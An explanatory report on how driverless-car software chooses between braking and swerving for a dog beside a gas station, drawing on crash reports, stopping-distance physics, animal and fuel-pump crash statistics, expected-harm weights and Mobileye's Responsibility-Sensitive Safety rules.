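# How driverless cars handle unusual hazards, such as a dog in the road beside a gas station

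## The dog, the gas station and the decision a driverless car faces

A driverless car is driven entirely by software, with no human watching the road. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest fleet in the United States, as taxis. Most of the driving is routine, such as keeping to the lane, stopping for red lights and giving way. It gets difficult when something unexpected is in the road, every available move may do some damage, and the software has about a second to choose one.

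Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph in the right-hand lane of a city street. Cars are queuing for a light in the lane to its left. A low kerb on its right separates the street from the forecourt of a gas station, where a woman is filling her tank at the nearest pump, a few metres beyond the kerb. A dog runs out of a gap in the queue 50 feet (15 metres) ahead, a distance the car will cover in a little over a second at its current speed. The car can brake hard in its lane, which on a dry road takes off most of its speed but perhaps not all, so it may still hit the dog. It can steer left into stationary cars with people in them. Or it can steer right over the kerb, missing the dog but continuing towards the pump.

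As of autumn 2026, searches of English-language news, the wider web and published crash narratives found no case of a self-driving car swerving for a dog and hitting a gas station. The closest case in the narratives happened in Miami in August 2025, when a Waymo car hit the wall of a gas station's shop at 9 mph. No dog was involved, and the self-driving software was off. According to the account Waymo filed, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11518*, a test driver had taken manual control, turned in to park and accelerated towards the wall. A Dutch newspaper story about a viral video from Los Angeles in June 2026, Metro's *Op hol geslagen Tesla zonder bestuurder richt ravage aan bij tankstation*, has a headline about a runaway Tesla causing havoc at a gas station, but the story describes the car spinning backwards in circles in the middle of the road and stopping against a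 fire hydrant. Metro says nobody knows whether Tesla's self-driving software was involved.

Human drivers have crashed while avoiding a dog and, separately, at a gas station. St. George News (2017) reported that a driver in Utah swerved for a dog and struck a parked vehicle with a mother and two small children inside. In Fox 2 Detroit's *Man careens into Warren gas station to avoid traffic accident*, a driver dodged a turning car and hit a pump, which started a fire.

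Finding no report of such a crash is weak evidence that none has happened. The main American record consists of reports that manufacturers and operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order counts a damaging impact with property as a crash, so a dented pump would qualify. But companies may black out the narrative, and Electrek, a news site about electric cars, puts the share of Tesla's reports with such redactions at 99.9 per cent. A Tesla could therefore have done exactly what the scenario describes without the public record showing it. Consumer Reports has also complained to NHTSA that the duty to report begins only once a company receives notice of the crash. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, the public tracker that holds the Miami narrative, is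 also incomplete. It listed 2,686 reports from 11 manufacturers, and only those that matched vehicles on the site's own rosters.

Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 for NHTSA. Of the 1,437 involving light vehicles, 144 were single-vehicle forward impacts, and in 21 of those the car hit a pedestrian or an animal (the count combines the two). Departures over the left and right edges of the road each made up about 1 per cent. Driverless cars therefore seldom left the road in these crashes, though the categories don't show why the few departures happened.

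### Who is driving

The search result also depends on which cars count as self-driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is on, and engineers call it an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 system relies on a human to take over when it prompts them. A Level 4 system, such as the one in a robotaxi, must be able to stop the car safely if nobody takes over. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere, but none is on the road. NHTSA's order treats a prototype as an ADS even with a test driver in the seat.

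Tesla has both driver-assistance and driverless systems. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance despite its name. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation into the estimated 2.9 million cars that have had FSD or its beta version. Tesla also runs a small number of taxis with nobody at the wheel. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* compares their 380,000 unsupervised miles with Waymo's 220 million, a difference that is largely why Waymo appears so often in the crash narratives.

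The press often blurs the difference between a driverless car and one with a driver using self-driving software. *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a crash involving a Tesla whose 26-year-old driver told police that it had been in full self-driving mode. Dashboard video shows the car travelling at about 70 mph, then braking and veering left before its right front struck the man. This was an evasive manoeuvre, which is sudden braking, steering or both to avoid a collision. Nobody has established whether the software or the driver performed it, so the case is almost useless as evidence of how software chooses between harms.

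An ADS works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. Regulators can further restrict where it runs. If Mondo's 2026 Bosnian news story *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* is right, California barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways after its cars entered work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock. But a city street with a dog on it and a gas station beside it is well within a robotaxi's ODD, so the operator cannot argue that the car was never supposed to be there.

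An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that the system must still handle. This scenario is the second kind, since loose dogs, queues at lights and gas stations are all ordinary. If one robotaxi ride in ten thousand meets a dog at short range, one time in fifty there is a pump within reach of a swerve, and one time in twenty the other lane is full, then the full combination occurs in one ride in ten million. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three conditions are independent. A single human driver could go a lifetime without meeting the combination, but Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to a company statement that Mondo quotes, so on these numbers its fleet would meet it about every twenty weeks.

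### From sensing to motion

The software has to do four jobs after the dog appears and before the car responds. Some developers train one large neural network to do all four together.

The perception system works out what is around the car and where. Cameras, and in many cars radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), feed software that keeps a list of objects, each with a class, position, size and speed. The sensors can miss a dog that is behind something, and better software cannot make them see through a parked van. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9822* describes a case in Tempe, Arizona, much like the scenario above, in which a domestic animal came out of a gap between queued vehicles into the path of a Waymo travelling at 21 mph. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10957*, from Phoenix, an animal entered the road from in front of a parked vehicle just as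 the Waymo was merging back into the lane after passing it.

It may also misclassify an object in plain view, or fail to classify it at all. *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* (Williams) describes owners' videos from August 2026 in which Teslas using driver assistance kept driving towards a fallen tree at night and, in another case, hit a log at 32 mph. Nobody has verified the videos, and the cars had an older computer and lower-resolution cameras. Small animals are even harder to recognise. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that when a car from the Austin company Avride ran over a duck, a resident wrote that it "didn't slow down or hesitate at all". An outside observer can't tell whether the software missed the duck or detected it and treated it as too small to brake for, which would be a quite different fault.

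Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Cars mostly follow lanes, but a running dog may stop suddenly, turn round or chase a ball, so a sensible predictor considers a wide range of paths and assigns each a probability. Waymo said its system had correctly identified the small dog that one of its cars killed in San Francisco in 2023, so the problem came after identification (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*). According to the company's statement in CarAdvice's *Autonomous car kills dog in San Francisco*, the dog ran from behind a parked vehicle on an "unusual path", fast and straight at the side of the car. The word "unusual" is questionable, since dogs fairly commonly run straight at things.

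Swerving depends more than braking on predicting where the dog will go. Steering behind the dog works only if it keeps going, while slowing down usually helps even if it turns back. Braking doesn't always help, however. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8612*, a Waymo braked heavily for a running dog in Phoenix, and the dog made contact with the car's rear side as it slowed. If the car had stayed at full speed, it might already have passed the dog.

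The planner generates possible paths, scores each with a cost function (a formula that turns a path into a number) and picks the path with the lowest score. It may treat a gas pump as just another stationary object, roughly the size of a refrigerator, and the forecourt as ordinary pavement. It treats them as a special danger only if someone gave pumps their own class, marked the forecourt on a map, or trained the system on enough examples to make it keep away. Driverless cars already have trouble with ordinary stationary objects, which together with a residual "other" group make up 111 of the 144 forward impacts in Wiacek's count. NHTSA has opened an investigation into how well Waymo's fifth-generation ADS avoids stationary objects.

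Braking in the lane can also lead to a crash. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10837* describes a Waymo that began braking for a dog in Los Angeles in May 2025. Its test driver took over and kept braking, and the dog crossed safely in front, but a passenger car behind swerved left and collided with the Waymo. A planner that evaluates only hazards ahead would miss this risk.

The control system then converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle, correcting both many times a second. It fails when the tyres have less grip than the planned path requires, for example on a wet road. A swerve that would have missed the pump by a metre then goes wider than planned.

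A car can do all four jobs well and still hit what is in front of it. In January 2026, a child ran into the road ahead of a Waymo in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's account in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA has opened an investigation, and its findings may differ from Waymo's account.

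### A ranking that nobody wrote

Engineers can determine how a car treats a dog and a gas pump without writing a list that ranks them. Suppose one engineer, thinking of pedestrians on pavements and not of dogs, writes a rule that the car must never leave the roadway in an emergency. On the street by the gas station, that car will always brake and may hit the dog. An engineer at another company lets the planner use any clear paved surface and penalises hitting any object equally. If there is a gap between the kerb and the pump, that car will steer into it. The two cars treat the dog's life and the woman's safety differently, though neither engineer ever weighed one against the other.

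A harm ranking in this sense is the order or set of weights, written down or implied, that leads a system to one bad outcome rather than another. It can come from almost any part of the software. A threshold that stops the car from braking for plastic bags also affects whether it brakes for ducks. A network trained on recordings of human drivers picks up their habits, including swerving for dogs if enough of them do.

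A real incident reveals such a ranking only if one knows what the software had registered and which other moves it had time for. A car that hits a dog it never detected, for example, has not ranked the dog's safety below anything else. Potter's *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* describes a Robotaxi that stopped at a row of flexible plastic posts, inched forward, paused and then pushed through them with passengers aboard. Its software may have put finishing the trip above a few bent posts, but it may instead have misjudged what the posts were, and TechRadar notes that a remote operator may have approved the move. Mondo reported that a Waymo in San Diego stopped on a railway crossing as the barriers came down, then reversed through one of them and broke it. Breaking a barrier to get off the tracks looks like a good ranking from the outside, but it doesn't explain why the car stopped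 on the tracks.

Answering all of that takes several kinds of evidence. Physics and the records of ordinary crashes can settle whether the swerve would be worth making, whoever is driving. Published software designs show which weights engineers wrote down. Laws and official guidelines set out which priorities a government would accept, and surveys record what people say they want, which may not be what they would do at the wheel. Safety-assurance methods and results from simulation and test tracks can indicate whether a maker would catch a bad ranking before the car reaches the street. Fleet reports record what has happened to animals, usually without explaining why the software acted as it did. Recalls and federal investigations sometimes supply that explanation, because in those cases the regulator can demand a company's internal data.

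## Braking or swerving: physics, crash records and expected harm

A car approaching a dog in the road can try to stop before reaching it or swerve around it. We can use school mechanics to calculate the distance each maneuver needs, which is the same whether a person or a computer is driving.

### How much road each move needs

Suppose the car is travelling at speed v when the dog appears. It carries on at that speed for a reaction time τ, and then the brakes slow it at a steady rate a. The distance it needs to stop is

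d = vτ + v²/(2a)

The vτ term is the distance the car travels before the brakes take effect. The braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

To swerve, the car has to move y metres sideways while still travelling forward at v. If the tyres can push it sideways with an acceleration a_y, the move takes √(2y/a_y) seconds, and the car needs a distance of

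d = v(τ + √(2y/a_y))

This grows only in proportion to speed. Braking therefore needs less road at low speeds and swerving needs less at high speeds. The two distances are equal when

v = 2a√(2y/a_y)

Software that reacts faster than a person shortens the stopping distance and the swerving distance by the same amount, so it doesn't change the speed above which swerving takes less room than stopping.

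Plausible values for a modern car on a dry road are a = 8 m/s² and a_y = 6 m/s². The calculation also assumes that 2 metres sideways is enough to clear the dog and that the software reacts in 0.3 seconds. The break-even speed is then about 47 km/h (29 mph), almost exactly the speed of the car in the scenario. The right-hand column of the table also includes the distance the car needs to straighten up within the same 2 metres of sideways movement.

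| Speed | Braking to a stop | Sidestepping 2 m | Sidestepping 2 m and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 7.7 m | 10.0 m | 13.0 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15.3 m | 15.0 m | 19.5 m |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 16.2 m | 15.5 m | 20.2 m |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 56.6 m | 31.0 m | 40.4 m |

With the dog 15 metres ahead, reacting quickly matters more than choosing between braking and swerving. The braking car needs about 30 centimetres more than that to stop, so it reaches the dog at roughly 2 m/s, less than 5 mph. The swerving car clears the dog by 3 centimetres, which is too little to rely on. A person who took 1.5 seconds to react would travel 20 metres before braking, and would hit the dog at the full 30 mph if it stood still.

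*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of models of human drivers, describes one by Park and colleagues in which the driver brakes first and steers only once braking can no longer prevent the collision. Another, by Shiller and Sundar, calculates the "last point" at which steering can still avoid the obstacle, which the sidestep formula estimates more crudely. Emergency steering is much more useful on a highway than on a city street because the distance between the last point for braking and the last point for steering grows with speed. At 50 km/h the two points are only 0.7 metres apart, which the car covers in a twentieth of a second. At 100 km/h they are nearly 26 metres apart, which gives the driver nine-tenths of a second.

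Even so, the simple formula makes swerving look better than it is. When the car clears the dog, it is still moving sideways at 4.9 m/s (11 mph). Cancelling that motion takes as long as building it up did, and another 2 metres of sideways travel. The car ends up 4 metres to the right of where it started, which on this street means over the kerb and most of the way to the pump. If the car instead begins straightening halfway through the move, it stays within 2 metres, but the move takes about 40 per cent longer. That raises the break-even speed to about 67 km/h (41 mph), so braking is clearly better at 30 mph.

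The tyres also have to share their grip between braking and steering. If they can supply 8 m/s² in any direction, a car that uses 6 of it to steer has √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3 m/s², left for slowing down. A car braking at the full 8 has no grip left for steering, although a mixture of the two may still be better than either alone.

The formula favours swerving more on a slippery road. If the surface halves the grip in every direction, the braking distance at 30 mph rises from 15.3 to 26.5 metres, while the swerving distance rises only from 15.0 to 19.5 metres, and the break-even speed drops to 33 km/h. But the formula assumes that the tyres provide all the sideways force the swerve requires, and on a wet street the car may slide wide instead.

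Real steering also takes time to act. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) reports tests of a system that moved a car aside by steering, by braking some wheels harder than others, or by both. All three methods worked, and the combination gave the most sideways movement. Uneven braking made up for some of the steering delay, but because of the front suspension's design, braking one front wheel harder also turned the steering wheel the other way, which undid part of the effect. The formula's "a_y = 6" doesn't account for the steering delay or this suspension effect.

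Human drivers mostly brake for obstacles. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) summarises a 1994 review by Adams and Place of track tests, simulator studies and accident data. They concluded that drivers tend to brake even though steering, alone or with braking, is the better way to avoid the obstacle, and that drivers are more willing to steer at higher speeds and shorter distances. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) also reports that braking is the most common response, and that few researchers have studied braking and steering together because the combination is so complex. The conclusion in favour of steering is less relevant to a dog beside a gas station, because it is based on whether the car misses the obstacle and not on what the car hits afterwards.

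### What happens when people swerve

Most crash records can't show how often swerving for an animal ends badly, because of how they define an animal crash.

In the United States, 210 people died in 2024 in crashes that began with a vehicle hitting an animal, compared with 234 in 2023 and 89 in 1975, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal records by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Hitting the animal was also the most harmful event for 133 of the 210, or 63 per cent. Rollovers were the most harmful event for another 26, and fixed objects and other moving vehicles for 16 each. These figures exclude crashes in which the driver swerved and missed the animal. If a driver avoids a dog but dies hitting a tree, the death is counted among the year's 7,979 fixed-object deaths, a total that does not show the dog's involvement.

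The 63 per cent in this table leaves 37 per cent, and those vehicles hit an animal too. Some of their drivers may also have swerved, before or after the impact, but the table doesn't show how many. Fox Weather's *Animal versus car collision deaths spike in fall* seems to misread this remainder. It cites IIHS for the claim that 37 per cent of deadly animal crashes don't result from hitting the animal, and blames swerving.

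*Nonfatal motor vehicle animal crash related injuries, United States, 2001-2002*, a study by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), included people who swerved to avoid animals. It used a sample of hospital records to estimate that emergency departments treated 26,647 vehicle occupants a year after crashes involving animals. It put deaths at about 200 a year, including drivers who ran off the road while avoiding an animal. Ann Dellinger of CDC's injury prevention team told the Bangor Daily News that about half of the injuries came from hitting the animal and half from swerving to avoid it. She said, "We can't really say whether it's better to brake or better to swerve."

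Hospital records alone can't show whether swerving or braking is safer, because they leave out drivers who weren't hurt. If 500 drivers swerve to avoid an animal and 500 brake, and five in each group are injured, the two moves are equally risky. If 900 swerve and 100 brake, again with five injured in each group, swerving is nine times safer per attempt. Yet the hospital would have the same ten patients in both cases, half from each group.

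*Patterns in deer-related traffic injuries over a decade* (Smoot, Zielinski and colleagues, 2010) has the same problem. It reviews the records of 157 patients treated at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota after deer crashes between 1997 and 2006. Of the 85 who had been in cars, 64 had swerved and 21 had hit the deer. The median injury score was 5 in both groups, on a scale where anything above 15 is severe. So among people hurt badly enough to reach a trauma centre, those who swerved were no worse off. The scores don't measure the chance of being hurt that badly, and Smoot and colleagues list the unknown number of harmless swerves as a limitation. Among motorcyclists the pattern was reversed, as 66 had hit the deer and only six had swerved. The doctors suspected that swerving on a motorcycle may work well, which would explain why so few riders who tried it became patients. That inference is as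 weak as concluding that swerving is dangerous in cars because most of the car patients had swerved.

In other records, hitting the animal accounts for more casualties than trying to avoid it. *Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022* found that in 78.8 per cent of injury cases the vehicle hit the animal and nothing further happened, and in another 12.1 per cent a car hit the animal and then left the road. Failed attempts at avoidance made up only a few per cent. All the fatal accidents began with a direct hit. Lithuanian drivers may swerve less, or the police there may be less likely to record a wildlife accident when the animal has run off and left no trace. In the United States, the Missouri State Highway Patrol's *Analysis of Deer Involvement in Missouri Traffic Crashes* (2005) found four deaths from striking deer in 2004 and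 one from avoiding them. It took both counts from the federal database, because the state's own records could not be used to identify crashes in which the driver missed the deer.

The best comparison of hitting and avoiding hazards covers objects but not live animals. Tefft (2016), in *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014*, started from national databases that code each crash but don't describe it. To check the codes, he read investigators' accounts of 132 crashes that might have involved debris and confirmed that 92 did. He then used the confirmed share for each type of crash to correct the national numbers. There were 426 injuries and 5.9 deaths per 1,000 crashes in which a driver had tried to avoid an object, compared with 141 injuries and 2.2 deaths per 1,000 in which the vehicle simply struck an object in its lane. Avoidance accounted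 for about 15 per cent of debris crashes but 37 per cent of the deaths (186 of 501).

That makes an avoidance crash roughly three times as harmful as a strike. But the data omit drivers who steered around debris safely and many who ran over something harmless, so we can't conclude that avoidance itself is three times as dangerous. A third of the debris crashes were on Interstate highways, where a swerve at 70 mph can roll a car, and the avoidance group includes at least one driver who only slowed down and was then hit from behind. In other avoidance crashes, one driver steered away from a refrigerator and hit a concrete barrier, another crossed three lanes to miss a garbage can and struck a guardrail, and another collided with the car alongside while avoiding a picnic cooler. These three drivers avoided a fairly soft or light obstacle but hit a hard or occupied one, which is also the danger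 of swerving around the dog.

By comparison, hitting an animal seldom hurts anyone in the car. CollisionWeek's *State Farm Reports 1.8 Million Animal Collisions in 12 Months* (2023) gives the insurer's estimate of 1.8 million for the year to June 2023. Police records contain far fewer. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) reports 350,000 crashes with deer and other large animals in 2017, causing 42,000 injuries and 300 deaths. *Investigating factors influencing fatalities and injuries in animal-vehicle crashes* (Zawad, Almannaa and Alkahtani, 2025) cites over 280,000 crashes, 27,000 injuries and 156 deaths for 2021. Dividing these injury counts by State Farm's total suggests about two injuries for every hundred animals hit, though this is only a rough estimate because the sources use different years and definitions.

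The danger to people in the car depends heavily on the animal's size. In the Saudi crashes that Zawad and colleagues analysed, 88 per cent of the animals were camels, and half of the crashes injured or killed somebody. Missouri's deer are closer in size to a large dog, though still heavier than most. Drivers there struck 1,150 deer in urban areas in 2004. None of those crashes killed anyone, and 6 per cent caused injuries. If a car hits an ordinary dog at city speed, its passengers are very unlikely to be seriously hurt, and the dog will suffer nearly all the harm.

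Advice to drivers mostly favours staying in the lane. State Farm's tips, which Fox Weather reprints, tell drivers to brake if they can avoid the animal and not to veer off the road if they can't. For debris, the AAA Foundation's page on Tefft's study recommends looking 12 to 15 seconds ahead and slowing as much as possible before contact. State Farm is an insurer, but its advice agrees with the distances in the table for city streets. Drivers only partly follow it. *Contradiction and Complacency Shape Attitudes towards the Toll of Roads on Wildlife* surveyed residents and visitors and found that 78 per cent reported braking to avoid animals and 49 per cent reported swerving, so many had done both. Nearly half said the animal's size would affect what they did.

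### Hitting a gas pump

If the car swerves right, it will cross the kerb towards a fuel pump with a person next to it. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) report *Fires at U.S. Service Stations* estimates that fire departments attended 5,020 fires a year at service stations between 2004 and 2008. These fires killed two people and injured 48 each year. The country had about 117,000 gas stations at the time, so an average station had a fire roughly once in 23 years. WKDQ's *Southern Indiana Gas Station Erupts in Flames* quotes newer NFPA figures of about 4,150 fires, three deaths and 43 injuries a year.

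These mild-looking numbers include many gas-station fires that had nothing to do with a collision. NFPA classes 61 per cent of the fires as vehicle fires, which means only that a vehicle burned, whether its engine caught fire while parked or it knocked over a pump. Another 12 per cent were rubbish fires. The summary doesn't give the share that began with a vehicle striking a pump. Fires that follow a crash are probably much deadlier than average. The U.S. Fire Administration found that collisions accounted for 60 per cent of fatal vehicle fires on roads in general from 2014 to 2016.

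Gas stations have equipment to stop a broken pump from spraying burning fuel. The fuel is in underground tanks, and at most stations a motor in the tank pushes it up through a pipe to the dispenser, which drivers call the pump. A shear valve sits in that pipe at about ground level. It has a deliberately weak groove, so when a car knocks the dispenser over, the pipe breaks there and a spring closes the valve below the break. This stops the tank from feeding a fire, but fuel already in the dispenser and hose can still burn, as can whatever is in the cars. The valve needs a firm anchor, or the whole pipe may bend or tear somewhere else. Staff can also press an emergency shut-off that cuts power to all the pumps, but someone has to be there and react quickly.

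A fire in Comox, British Columbia, shows that a crash at a pump can destroy a gas station even when little gasoline spills. According to Fire Fighting in Canada's *Comox gas station engulfed in flames following crash at the pump*, only three or four litres of gasoline burned, all from the pump and hose that the vehicle had hit. But the fire also burned through a hose and released propane from cylinders kept nearby, and the blaze destroyed the station and the attached restaurant. Fire Engineering's *Preplanning Service Stations* recommends that fire crews plan for similar complications, such as tankers and propane-powered vehicles at the pumps, or a baby strapped into a burning car.

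News reports of cars hitting pumps have very mixed endings:

| Place | What the vehicle did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren, Michigan | Turned away from a car making a U-turn and knocked over a pump | Fire, no injuries |
| Taylor, Michigan | Veered into a pump where another car was refuelling | Both cars burned, no injuries |
| Saugus, Massachusetts | Left the road and hit a pump | Fire, driver unhurt |
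| Dania Beach, Florida | Struck a pump hard enough to send it almost to the next road | Fire, one death |
| Lahoma, Oklahoma | Left a highway and hit two pumps | Explosions, driver killed |

The driver in Warren told Fox 2 Detroit that by the time he had turned away from the other car, his own was out of control. He avoided hitting a car with crumple zones and airbags, but could no longer control what he hit instead. In Taylor, bystanders ran towards the fireball and pulled people, including a child, out of the car that had been refuelling, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Video shows Taylor gas station igniting after driver loses control*. The owner of the Saugus station told WHDH that he had pressed the emergency button before leaving the building. A clerk in Lahoma also pressed the emergency button and kept the fire from spreading, but the driver died, according to Fox News' *Explosion From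 Crash Into Gas Station Kills Oklahoma Driver* (2015). One of the pumps there flew about 100 feet. The crash in Dania Beach killed someone even though nobody was using the pump, Insurance Journal (2017) reports.

These five crashes, two of them fatal, can't be used to estimate a death rate, because reporters cover fireballs but rarely a car that bends a pump at walking pace. The cases suggest that speed matters, since in both fatal crashes the car threw a pump a long way or nearly did. They also show that people sometimes have time to escape a fire. For the woman filling her tank, the car may be a greater danger than fire, because a vehicle arriving at 20 or 30 mph can crush her against her own car even if a valve keeps the fuel from igniting.

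Swerving left, or towards the parked cars on many streets, has a similar problem. St. George News reports that when the driver in Utah swerved for a dog and hit a parked car, a mother inside had just unbuckled her daughter and was tending to a seven-week-old baby. She saw the other vehicle in her mirror in time to brace herself and hold on to the baby, and nobody in the parked car was injured. The driver, who was cited for improper lane travel, had risked three people for one dog, very likely without knowing they were there.

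### How much the dog has to count

The choice can now be set out as a sum. Count one serious human injury as 1 and the death of the dog as w, some fraction of that. Suppose that braking in the lane kills the dog with probability p and hurts no one else. Suppose that swerving saves the dog for certain but seriously injures a person with probability q. The expected harm, meaning each harm multiplied by its probability, is pw for braking and q for swerving. Swerving is the less harmful choice only if

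w > q/p

If we assume p = 0.8 and q = 0.01, swerving causes less expected harm only if the dog's death counts for more than 0.0125, or 1/80, of a serious human injury. Someone who would let 100 dogs die to prevent one such injury should therefore brake, while someone who would accept at most 50 deaths should swerve. Planners that compute expected harm make the same kind of calculation with many more terms.

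Hard braking also has a cost to people, because a car behind may hit the one that brakes, as in the Los Angeles case. If braking seriously injures someone in this way with probability r, the condition becomes

w > (q − r)/p

With r = 0.004, also an assumed value, swerving is the better choice if the dog is worth more than about 1/133 of a serious injury. If r were larger than q, swerving would be better even for someone who gave the dog no weight. Strictly, r is the extra rear-end risk compared with swerving, since a driver who swerves usually brakes as well. A planner that checks for a car close behind can estimate r at that moment, and r is zero when the road behind is empty.

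| Assumed situation | p | q | r | Weight at which swerving breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0 | 1/80 |
| Another car close behind | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 1/133 |
| Braking nearly stops the car | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 1/20 |
| Person within reach of the swerve | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Nearly stops, and person within reach | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The bottom row most resembles the gas station case. At 30 mph, with 15 metres to spare and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the braking car reaches the dog at under 5 mph, so p = 0.8 looks far too high. Most dogs should survive a bump at that speed, although a small one could still go under a wheel. If the dog appears only 10 metres ahead, the braking car would reach it at about 20 mph, which could well kill it, but swerving would fail too because the 2-metre sidestep needs 15 metres of road. On a city street, p is rarely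 high when there is still enough room to swerve successfully.

Swerving can work better than braking if the dog is near the edge of the car's path and moving 1 metre sideways is enough to miss it. At 30 mph, that move takes less than 12 metres of road, while braking over the same distance only slows the car to about 17 mph. If the strip of road beside the car is clear and empty, the car should swerve, because q is then close to zero and almost any weight given to the dog justifies the move. This is a small adjustment within the street, which is very different from driving onto a forecourt.

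Swerving doesn't always save the dog, because the dog may turn back. If swerving kills the dog with probability p′, the denominator shrinks from p to p − p′. With p = 0.8 and an assumed p′ of 0.3, the starting case changes from 1/80 to 1/50. Once swerving is no better for the dog than braking, no weight justifies it unless the road behind the car is more dangerous than the road beside it.

Crash records can partly replace some of the assumed numbers. For a rough check on q, TxDOT's *First Harmful Event of Crashes and Injuries by Severity 2023* lists 31,050 crashes in rural Texas that began with hitting a fixed object. They killed 492 people and seriously injured 1,919, or about 0.078 deaths and serious injuries per crash. If a failed swerve is as harmful as one of those crashes, q = 0.01 means that about one swerve in eight ends in such a crash. That rate seems high for a car with a good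 view of its surroundings and plausible for a panicking driver, but this is a guess. Rural speeds also make each crash worse than it would be in a city, and hitting a pump with a customer beside it is worse than hitting a pole.

The formula above for the dog leaves out harm to people from hitting the animal, so it stops applying when the collision itself could seriously injure someone. In the same Texas records, 5,557 animal crashes killed 18 people and seriously injured 122, or about 0.025 deaths or serious injuries per crash. The rate is about twice as high in *Pay or prevent?*, a study of São Paulo state in Brazil, where nearly half of the fatal crashes involved motorcycles. On the Texas figures, if braking were certain to end in a strike, swerving would be safer for people as long as fewer than about one swerve in three ended in a fixed object. Protecting people may therefore be a good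 reason to swerve for a cow at 60 mph, but it is not a good reason to swerve for a terrier at 30 mph.

Measuring q properly would require counting the swerves that did no harm. The AAA Foundation plans a study of animal crashes that includes drivers who crashed while avoiding an animal. It would improve on the CDC's figures from 2001 and 2002 but would still miss drivers who avoided an animal safely. Fleet operators could do better, because a robotaxi's logs can record every hard steering move, including the harmless ones. A value for r would need similar data on hard braking. The value of p has the least evidence behind it. The federal database of fatal crashes doesn't record what kind of animal was involved, and nobody has to report whether it lived.

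## How driving software ranks harms

A planner must choose between braking and swerving in a fraction of a second, with only rough estimates of the harm each could do. Engineers can write rules about which moves the car may make, calculate an expected penalty for every path, or train a neural network on driving data. Working systems often combine these methods. Companies publish little about their planners, and the clearest descriptions come from university researchers and from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

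### Rules about which crashes to avoid

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics, starting from five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see well, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. RSS limits the paths available to any planner but leaves the choice among them to the planner.

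The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 a_brake) − v_f²/(2 a_front)

v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at a_acc until it responds, and then brakes at a_brake or harder. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at a_front, the hardest braking the rear car must allow for. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

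Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph, the response time is 0.3 seconds, and the three accelerations are 2, 6 and 8 m/s². These values are assumptions, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't specify them. The rear car then has to stay at least 9.2 metres behind. For a dog standing in the lane, the last term is zero, so the distance rises to 20.5 metres. The dog in the scenario appears at 15 metres, so the car is already too close and has to brake.

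If the planner assumed that cars in front could brake infinitely hard, it would have to treat every moving car as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow. If it assumed too little braking, it might hit somebody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values. They also prove that cars never collide if they all follow the rules and their assumptions about each other hold. The proof proceeds from one safe moment to the next, showing that whenever two cars get too close, the required response either restores a safe distance or stops them before they touch.

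Dogs don't follow these rules, so the proof doesn't cover them, but two of the rules still apply to the car. The rule about poor visibility applies before the dog is in sight. If the planner assumes that something could come out of the queue 15 metres ahead, the values above limit the car to 25 mph, or to just under 20 mph if it assumes 10 metres. At those speeds, the car could stop for the dog without needing to swerve.

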